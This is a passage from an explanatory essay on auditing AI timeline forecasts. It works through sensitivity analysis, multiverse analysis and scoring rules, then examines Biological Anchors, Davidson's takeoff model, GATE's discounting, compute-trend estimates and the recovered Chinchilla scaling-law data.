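To calculate the numerator, the auditor fixes X at some value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X. The numerator is the variance of those averages. Dividing it by the total variance of Y gives the index, which is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of X.

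The simple extrapolation is small enough to do by hand:

time to target = doubling time × number of doublings

Suppose that the two inputs are independent and lognormal. Let the doubling time have an 80% range of 89 to 197 days, and the number of doublings an 80% range of 6.3 to 12.7. The width of the second range comes from disagreement about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add:

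Var(ln time) = Var(ln doubling time) + Var(ln number of doublings)

An 80% range of a normal distribution is 2.56 standard deviations wide. The standard deviation of the log doubling time is therefore ln(197/89) / 2.56, or 0.310, and that of the log number of doublings is ln(12.7/6.3) / 2.56, or 0.274. Squaring them gives variances of 0.096 and 0.075. The doubling time accounts for 56% of the total and the definition of the target for 44%. (Without rounding the numbers of doublings first, the split is 57 to 43.)

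The median wait is 3.2 years, with an 80% range of 1.9 to 5.5 years. If METR established that the doubling time was exactly 132 days, the middle of its range, the range for the wait would narrow to between 2.3 and 4.6 years. Measured in years instead of logarithms, the indices are 54% and 42%, and the remaining 4% comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

Larger models usually have no such formula, so the auditor has to estimate the indices from many runs. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) is about finding estimators and designs that need fewer runs.

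The doubling time has the better NUSAP pedigree of the two, although an auditor looking only at these shares would start with it.

METR derives the doubling time from measurements, though on tasks that are only a proxy for real work. The time horizon that a superhuman coder needs is an educated guess that nobody can yet validate. It deserves a closer look than the doubling time because it accounts for a large share of the forecast's variance and has very weak support.

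### Replacing the structure

The 56% and 44% shares are based on the assumption that growth is exponential, which varying the two inputs cannot test. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the median wait falls from 3.2 years to 2.2. The shares also change, to about 78% for the doubling time and 22% for the target, because later doublings are so short that a higher target adds little delay. A Sobol index describes the model, so if the model is wrong, the ranking of the inputs may be wrong too.

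Saltelli and colleagues describe a case from the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The safety model had 286 sub-models. Its builders assumed that water would seep through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found that a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests had reached the depth of the repository, which meant that water had got there within decades. The revised rate was around three metres a year, so testing every value in the original range would not have helped. The critics whom Saltelli and colleagues cite blame the structure of the model, which treated the rock as uniform when it had cracks.

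An auditor therefore has to build or borrow a model with a different structure. The full TIMER study, *Uncertainty assessment of the IMAGE/TIMER B1 CO2 emissions scenario*, compared results from six energy models for this reason. If several structures are plausible, the auditor can run each of them in combination with the other choices.

This is the idea behind multiverse analysis. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that researchers can turn the same raw data into many data sets, depending on whom they exclude and how they code the answers. They proposed analysing all the reasonable versions. Their example was a psychological study of whether women's religiosity depends on fertility and relationship status. In a talk with the same title, Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019) give the original result as p =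 .012, which would normally count as fairly strong evidence of an effect. They concluded from the multiverse analysis that a single data set can be misleading.

Specification-curve analysis is closely related, and *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualising such results, notes that some researchers treat the two as one method. Each complete set of choices is called a "specification", and the analyst typically sorts the results by size to see which choices go with high or low ones. In extreme-bounds analysis, an older method from economics, the analyst looks only for the smallest and largest results.

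This small multiverse for the time-horizon extrapolation combines three starting horizons (METR's 3.1 hours, its earlier 1.5 hours, and Naam's 16 minutes) with two targets, two doubling times and two curve shapes. The entries are waiting times in years.

| Start and target | Constant 89 days | Constant 197 days | Shrinking from 89 days | Shrinking from 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours to 250 hours | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
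| 1.5 hours to 250 hours | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 16 minutes to 250 hours | 2.4 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 3.1 hours to 20,000 hours | 3.1 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 hours to 20,000 hours | 3.3 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 16 minutes to 20,000 hours | 3.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The nine shortest waits all use the 89-day doubling time, and every wait longer than four and a half years comes from a slow pace that never speeds up. Half of the waits are shorter than 3.2 years, but 3.2 years is not a median forecast, because adding another slow scenario would change that share without any new evidence about AI. According to *IPMAN*, scholars tend to favour using a multiverse to learn about the specifications, and to warn against reading it as a set of estimates.

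Some combinations may not belong in the table. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) allows analysts to drop those that are invalid or unjustified, and requires the rest to answer the same question. Otherwise, results that differ because they answer different questions look like uncertainty about a single answer. Naam's 16-minute figure comes from real work inside a company, while the 20,000-hour target refers to METR's tasks, so the bottom row arguably mixes two scales. Without that row, the longest wait is 7.4 years instead of 8.7.

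### Scoring predictions

So far the auditor has compared the model with its description, its past and its alternatives. A harder test is whether the model can predict something the forecaster did not know when building it. To score such predictions fairly, the auditor needs a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

The Brier score is the standard example. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected penalty is

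p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability q equals the believed probability p. This would not hold if the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square. Someone who believed 30% would then expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when they report zero.

For a whole distribution over dates, the auditor can compute the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by this date?" and add it up over all dates. This is the continuous ranked probability score:

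CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by date t, T is the actual date, and the bracketed term is 1 from T onward and 0 before it. The score rewards forecasters for being close and for not being overconfident.

AGI has no arrival date to check forecasts against yet, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. The auditor can score intermediate predictions instead. She might fit a trend to the time horizons of AI models released before a chosen date, use it to predict the time horizons of later models, and check whether it scores better than a simpler rule. However, the later models are not independent tests, because they share methods, hardware and often a developer. If the prediction fails, she also won't know whether the fault lies in the forecast's data, parameters or structure, a difficulty that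 Saltelli and colleagues take from the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. And a forecasting model that accurately predicts next year's benchmark results may still be wrong about what happens when AI does most AI research.

### Who asked, and who is affected

A forecast can pass all these tests and still be of little use to the people who rely on it. Lo Piano and colleagues describe a criticism that models of human water use predict the most likely future, when planners need to know which future people want and how different policies would affect it. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI forecasts. They recommend forecasts that are conditional on policy, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can say little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

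The auditor should also ask who benefits from an assumption. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, advises AI policymakers to identify whom an assumption serves and whether those people represent everyone with a stake. He also questions the assumption that AI development is a race among states, which a scenario writer could easily build into a timeline without defending it. An assumption that serves somebody's interests can still be true, so the auditor should use the answer only to decide where to demand better evidence.

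People outside the field can change the outcome of an audit. Saltelli and colleagues mention an analysis of the costs of a large nuclear accident in which auditors listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions. Most of the stakeholders who were shown the list rejected the model as a policy tool because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious.

### The auditor's own choices

An auditor has as much freedom as a forecaster. Lo Piano and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor has to decide which inputs are uncertain, what ranges to give them and which method to use, and that an opponent could contest each decision. She can make almost any forecast look fragile by choosing wide ranges, or solid by choosing narrow ones.

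In the Sobol example, the share of variance due to the curve's shape depends on which alternative she tests. Suppose she adds the shape as a third input, with even odds that doubling times stay constant or that each is 10% shorter than the last. The shape then accounts for about 21% of the variance. If each is only 5% shorter, the shape accounts for about 6%. She could report either number and truthfully say that she had tested the structural assumption.

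An auditor can preregister her checks by publishing the list of tests, the ranges and the size of change that will count as important before she runs anything. This stops her from searching for the test that makes a forecast she dislikes look worst. However, *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) notes that results can still vary among researchers who follow preregistered protocols, because the protocols leave some decisions implicit.

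Several auditors can also work separately. In *A many-analysts approach to the relation between religiosity and well-being*, 120 teams each wrote a plan and then analysed the same data. All but three found that religious people report higher well-being, with intervals that excluded zero, so the result evidently did not depend much on who did the analysis. Auditors of AI timelines would probably agree less, since Lifland and Jurkovic were far apart on a single parameter.

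The other main remedy is to publish every specification, including those that leave the forecast unchanged, so that readers can see whether a striking result is typical or rare. Somebody still has to choose which specifications to include, and Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. Critics can at least add missing specifications once the others are published.

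The economist Edward Leamer, quoted by Saltelli and colleagues, argued that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The waits in the table above run from 1.2 to 8.7 years. That range is narrow enough to decide whether to prepare for superhuman coders at all, but too wide to decide whether to start a safety project that needs five years.

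## What do models built on brain comparisons and economic growth take for granted?

Compute-based models, unlike extrapolations of time horizons, include a theory of why AI systems improve. They predict that the target system will arrive when developers have as much effective compute as it requires. That requirement is the hardest number to estimate because nobody has built the system yet, and forecasters have often based their estimates on biology.

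Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered this approach by comparing the speed of computers with that of the brain. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s. Cotra's Biological Anchors report instead estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain, which is far more than the compute needed to run one.

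### Biological Anchors, step by step

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She first estimated how much compute developers would need to train it with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons, or anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes, around 750 million. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first animals with neurons. The other three assume a neural network comparable to the brain and differ in how far ahead it must learn to plan: seconds, hours to days, or up to years. Longer planning horizons make training more expensive. (They are not the time horizons that METR measures.)

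Each anchor has a wide probability distribution around its median. The medians, in FLOP, are:

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Brain-like network, short planning horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Brain-like network, medium planning horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
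| Brain-like network, long planning horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

The last two columns come from her second step, a forecast of algorithmic progress, which she assumed would eventually run out. In the third step she projected how much compute the largest training run could use, given falling hardware prices and growing budgets. The size of the world economy eventually limits those budgets. She then combined the anchors:

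P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + w₆F₆(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability, under anchor i, that the compute available in year t meets that year's requirement, and wᵢ is the anchor's weight. The weights add up to 90%, according to a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The spreadsheet's median date for transformative AI was 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at about 15%, but thought that anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible. She also thought the median could plausibly lie anywhere from 2040 to 2090. When she posted the report as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread its key graphs without the rest of the report.

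### The price of a factor of ten

If effective compute grows g-fold each year, a requirement ten times as high delays arrival by

1 / log₁₀(g) years

Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold. The table adds a slower case in which budgets stop growing, but each year a dollar buys 40% more compute and algorithms become 30% more efficient.

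| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay per factor of ten | Delay from medium to long planning horizon | Delay from lifetime to evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.8 years | 13.5 years | 50 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 6.3 years | 23 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 years | 3.4 years | 13 years |

The choice of anchor could therefore move the date by half a century if growth is slow, but by little more than a decade if growth is fast.

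GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which was 11.5 factors of ten short of the medium-horizon anchor. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach the anchor in about 21 years, around 2041. At 10.7-fold growth, they would reach it around 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because her model limits budgets and algorithmic gains, and each factor of ten takes longer once they reach those limits.

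### Do the anchors constrain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, rejected the whole method in 2021. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to discover new approaches that nobody could model as a steady gain in efficiency, just as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first. Jennifer Lin warned in an external review (2022) that the architectures of the time might never scale to general intelligence, and that nobody knew how to specify a set of alternatives that developers could search efficiently and that contained one that would. Both critics doubted that more compute can make up for a missing idea, but Yudkowsky's argument makes the date earlier, while Lin's could make it much later.

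The evolution anchor is the easiest to mock, because nematode worms account for more than 90% of its computation. One critic took this as a sign that the report's estimates no longer had any basis in reality. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the result hardly changes if we keep only the anchor based on a brain-like network that plans hours to days ahead.

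Alexander's answer defends the median well but not the tails. At Cotra's pace, effective compute would reach about 10³² FLOP by 2036, above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors but below those of the other four. The 15% chance by 2036 therefore depends heavily on the low anchors. Someone who plans around an early percentile because they fear a late warning is relying on the part of the distribution that Alexander's answer defends poorly.

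David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, mainly questioned how it combined the anchors. Cotra averaged their distributions. Bayesian reasoning would instead merge two normal distributions for the same quantity into a single normal distribution, giving more weight to the more precise one. If one anchor puts the requirement at 10³¹ FLOP and another at 10³⁵, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, both methods give a central estimate of 10³³, but the standard deviation is 2.8 orders of magnitude with averaging and 1.4 with the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method suits two noisy measurements of one quantity. Averaging seems the better choice here because Cotra's anchors are closer to rival hypotheses, most of which must be wrong, but it is still a structural assumption that few readers of the 2050 forecast would notice.

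The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. With enough growth, developers would eventually have the computing power even to replay evolution. Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. He thought developers would probably reach some of the report's most extreme milestones this century, which strongly suggests that transformative AI is feasible by the century's end.

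The bound depends on the assumption that nostalgebraist identified. For developers to reach the evolution anchor's 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100, the compute in the largest training run must grow by a factor of 10¹³ in 80 years, or about 45% a year on average. Alexander replies that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the bound hardly matters. Even if the bound holds, it only gives a latest date for AI, and an official deciding whether to prepare for AI in the next ten years needs to know how early it could arrive.

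Karnofsky also used the report in a 2021 summary of the evidence, which gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A red team (a group that sets out to find faults) checked the summary in 2022. It fitted curves to three of the forecasts he cited and concluded that his figures were consistent with them, though none of the curves gave more than 42% by 2060. The mismatch arose because the red team fitted each curve only to the probabilities for 2036 and 2100. Its curves for Biological Anchors give about 40% by 2060, although the report gives 50% by 2050. The red team also asked Karnofsky to explain how he had weighted his sources, which was a stronger criticism.

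Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, admired Cotra's framework but not its numbers. He recalls putting his own values into her spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters should admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they remain central. He had also argued that the framework assumes very little, since someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a higher compute requirement. But a framework that can fit almost any opinion provides little evidence for any particular date, so the evidence has to come from the inputs.

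### The input that failed

Alexander says Cotra's projections of spending and hardware prices turned out fairly close to what happened. This fits with Sarma and colleagues' view that compute trends are among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Cotra made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a larger one by estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year. Alexander puts the actual figure at about 200%, though algorithmic progress is difficult to measure.

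Cotra's main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three and a half years, or a gain of 22% to 41% a year. This was because she thought researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that does not exist yet, and that such a system might require progress on several partly separate problems. Alexander points to later research which found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, so little room for improvement remained.

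Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that some readers would want to adjust her figure in the other direction. But this caveat did little to widen the forecast. According to Alexander, the model assigned less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.

According to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Ajeya Cotra's model was overconfident partly because it treated the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as single fixed values. A fixed input has a Sobol index of zero no matter how wrong it is, so a formal sensitivity analysis would have ranked algorithmic progress last unless the analyst had first given it a range. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040.

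### Davidson's model of the final stretch

Biological Anchors treats the arrival of transformative AI as a single threshold. Davidson (2023), in the Open Philanthropy report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100%. He called this period takeoff. In his model, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs and more research. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and the next systems can automate more. Davidson assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods rather than from a new paradigm.

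The "FLOP gap" is the ratio between the effective compute needed to automate all tasks and the amount needed to automate 20% of them. A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calls it the most important parameter in the model. Davidson's central estimate is a factor of 10,000, with a further factor of 100 between 1% and 20% automation. He based it on seven considerations, one of which again draws on biology, namely how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

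If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, developers would need about seven years to increase it 10,000-fold. Davidson's main result was a takeoff of about three and a half years, which requires average growth of 14-fold a year. The extra growth has to come from the feedback from AI to research and investment. An auditor who doubts that feedback could switch it off, which would roughly double the length of the takeoff.

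The total requirement is the other dominant input, because it determines when takeoff begins. In 2025 John Crox updated the model, which had originally predicted full automation in about 2040, and reported what each change did:

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth figures only | late 2034 |
| New estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
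| Both | late 2028 |

The larger of the two shifts in Crox's forecast came from his judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admitted was hard to ground in data. Using Davidson's gap to extrapolate from those systems, he estimated that full automation would require 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Corrected growth figures caused the smaller shift, although Alexander presents them as the explanation for the whole result. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending, and his final average was 2030. That date agrees with many current forecasts but doesn't independently confirm them, because it depends on a guess about what AI could do in late 2024.

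### GATE and the choice to invest

Davidson acknowledged that his model did not explain why companies invest. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, makes investment a choice. At each moment an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research on chips and algorithms. Investment in AI increases effective compute, which automates tasks and raises output, leaving more to invest.

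In GATE, automation starts when effective compute passes a threshold and then rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If the FLOP gap between that threshold and full automation is a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks humans still did at the start. GATE sets the training requirement by the same method as Biological Anchors and Davidson's model, so agreement among the three would be weak evidence that the requirement is right.

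GATE also includes something that Biological Anchors lacked. Developers can get better results from a trained model by letting it compute for longer on each task. If a model's training took C units of effective compute and its users can multiply its run-time compute by ι, its capability corresponds to

C × ι^(1/m)

where m is probably between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase at run time is worth a tenfold increase in training. This helps with a dispute about Yudkowsky's prediction. Some of his defenders see the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which use far more run-time compute, as exactly the kind of shift he expected. Alexander considers them too small a change to count. One factor of ten is worth about a year at recent growth rates, which favours Alexander, though the formula treats run-time compute as a substitute for training and would miss any ability that it alone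 makes possible.

Several of GATE's simplifications bias its forecasts in known directions. It leaves out shortages of training data, which makes automation look too easy. It also underestimates growth because it ignores AI's effect on research outside computing. Its planner counts benefits of research that private companies cannot capture, so it invests more than they would. Users can correct for this by lowering the planner's perceived returns to research.

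Another option makes the planner unsure how much effective compute is needed for automation. The planner assigns probabilities to several curves, some of which level off before AI can do every task. Doubts about full automation can delay the planner's investment, but the true curve reaches full automation under every setting of this option.

### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

GATE's planner chooses the path of investment that maximises

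∫₀^∞ e^(−(β − g_L)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, and the fraction turns consumption into welfare. The other symbols stand for rates and preferences:

- β is the rate of pure time preference, at which the planner discounts welfare merely because it comes later.
- g_L is the rate of population growth. It offsets part of β because more people will be there to benefit.
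- η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

*GATE* notes that changing the discount rate or risk aversion alters how aggressively the planner invests in AI research. The objective shows in which direction. Suppose the planner gives up a little consumption now and invests it at an interest rate r. The loss of welfare per dollar today is c^(−η). If consumption per person grows at rate g, that value falls by ηg a year, and time preference takes off another β. Population growth cancels out, because the returns have to be shared among more people, whose greater number also counts for more. The planner is indifferent when the return exactly makes up for both losses:

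r = β + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. With a time preference of 1%, a risk aversion (η) of 2 and growth of 2% a year, the required return is 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. If AI raised growth to 20%, the required return would be 41%, because people would soon be so much richer that the planner would need a very high return to justify taking anything from the present. Halving η to 1 would lower the required return to 21%, while cutting time preference from 1% to zero would lower it by only one percentage point. η is therefore the first parameter to examine in forecasts of explosive growth.

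A much simpler economy shows how this affects dates. In it, output is proportional to capital, the net return r is fixed at 10%, and the population doesn't grow. GATE approaches an economy of this general type as automation proceeds. The Ramsey rule then gives a growth rate of (r − β)/η, and the planner invests a share of net income equal to that rate divided by r.

| Time preference β | Risk aversion η | Yearly growth | Share of income invested | Time to grow tenfold |
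|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.0% | 90% | 26 years |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5% | 45% | 51 years |
| 3% | 2 | 3.5% | 35% | 66 years |
| 1% | 3 | 3.0% | 30% | 77 years |

All four planners have the same technology and beliefs about it, so if some level of AI required a tenfold larger economy, differences in their preferences alone would move its arrival by half a century. The first row is a useful extreme case, since no real society is likely to invest 90% of its income.

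Whether β and η are value judgements depends on what the model is used for. Someone working out how much society ought to invest has to decide how much the welfare of later and richer people should count. If β is zero, a year of someone's life counts equally whenever they live it. The population term is also an ethical choice, because a planner who cared only about average welfare would leave it out. For someone predicting what investors will do, the same parameters describe behaviour, and their correct values are a question of fact. The model in *GATE* can be used either way. Its planner is benevolent, but *GATE* also suggests that the resulting path may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive. A user who sets β to zero on moral grounds and then treats the result as a forecast is assuming that investors share those morals.

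Risk aversion is harder to interpret because the parameter that sets it, η, also governs the trade-off between poorer and richer generations. In the basic version of GATE, the planner knows the future, so η affects only that trade-off. When the user turns on uncertainty, η also determines how cautious the planner is. A user who raises η to represent nervous investors will therefore also make the planner less willing to save for richer descendants, and both changes can delay AI.

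An auditor can test a chosen pair of values against investors' behaviour. GATE does not model interest rates, but it reports consumption, so she can calculate how fast consumption per person grows and use the Ramsey rule to find the implied return. If that return is 15% for the present year while safe long-term loans pay 4%, either the planner's preferences differ from those of actual investors or the investors do not expect the growth in the forecast.

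## What do forecasts of computing power and algorithmic progress assume?

Compute-based timelines such as Biological Anchors and GATE need one growth rate for compute and another for algorithmic progress. Both rates depend on judgment as well as data, because whoever estimates them has to choose which AI systems to count, estimate figures that companies keep secret, and decide when the trend begins.

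### Building a compute trend

Most published figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it set a record on a well-known benchmark, is historically important, is used by many people, or has a paper with more than 1,000 citations.

When developers don't publish a model's training compute, Epoch can often work it out from the hardware:

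training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to these methods, puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. If a developer doesn't report it, Epoch estimates it from similar models of the same period. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. The training run uses 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the assumed utilisation can determine whether a model's estimate falls above or below it.

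Some companies do not disclose their hardware. For an analysis of compute trends in China, Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. It considered these estimates more speculative than most and left them out of its main dataset. Excluding them was sensible, because using them to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular. Epoch AI labels each estimate in its *Data on AI Models* to show whether it expects the estimate to be right to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

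If all of these estimates are three times too low, the growth rate calculated from them is still correct, but it will be too low if only the recent estimates are. For example, if the figures for 2020 are right and those for 2026 are three times too low, true growth is sixfold a year when measured growth is fivefold. This kind of error is plausible because leading developers now publish fewer details than before.

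The choice of models makes a larger difference. These growth rates all come from Epoch's 2024 analysis, with data up to May of that year:

| Models counted | Growth per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1-fold | 4.9 years |
| Ten largest at the time of release, since 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.1 years |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown in 2018 | 4.2-fold | 4.8 years |
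| The same, but including two AlphaGo systems | 3.3-fold | 5.8 years |
| All notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ten largest language models, after mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 4.3 years |

The Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute on simulated games. They used so much compute that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch reasonably excluded them as untypical of modern AI, but including just these two systems lowers the recent growth rate from 4.2 to 3.3.

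The 9.5-fold rate has a different cause. Early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of their day, so for a few years developers could scale them up much faster than the field as a whole was growing. Language models caught up in about 2020. A forecaster who extrapolated 9.5-fold growth from there would have assumed that they could keep outgrowing the field even after catching up.

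Epoch recommended summarising all this as growth of four to five times a year. As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, to December 2023, and got 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lower rate and 8 × 10²⁵ at the higher one. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. This was a weak test, since Epoch had already used Gemini Ultra to estimate the trend. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have estimated growth of 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, depending on the selection, and the same extrapolation would have given about 2 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

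Later models are a fairer test of the forecast. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if training compute grows fourfold a year and 1.1 × 10²⁷ if it grows fivefold. Epoch AI's figure lies between the two, so the forecast held up for that year, although larger runs may have gone undisclosed.

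Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. It now defines frontier models as those among the five largest when released. For all notable models since 2010, it estimates 4.4-fold growth a year. Over five years, using the fivefold rate instead of the 4.4-fold rate nearly doubles the projected compute.

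### How long can the trend last?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. If that share starts at a tenth, the largest run would need the entire supply after 3.3 years.

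Developers can put off a slowdown in compute growth by training for longer, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes this point by comparing the actual trend with one in which every training run lasts a year. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that the top laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, so their share can keep growing for now. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch thinks speeding up production further would take dramatic economic changes.

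A constant growth rate is a structural assumption that can be expected to stop holding at some point. A forecast for 2035 depends on when that happens, though one for 2027 may not depend on it much.

### Recovering the data behind the Chinchilla law

Developers also have to decide how to divide their compute between a larger model and more training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find the best division. They used three methods, one of which was to fit this formula:

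L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other terms give the rest of the loss, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. The formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team then trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

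In 2024, four Epoch AI researchers tried to reproduce the fit using data recovered from a chart in the original paper (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*). They converted the PDF into a format that stores each point's position and colour. The horizontal position gave the training compute, the vertical position the model size, and the colour the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the loss values to about 0.01. They recovered 245 points and excluded five models that had very little training data for their size.

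Fitting the same formula to the remaining 240 points gave different parameters:

| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The differences in A and α could be due to chance, but those in E and β are too large for that. The original estimates also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the rest of the original paper. The team's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla.

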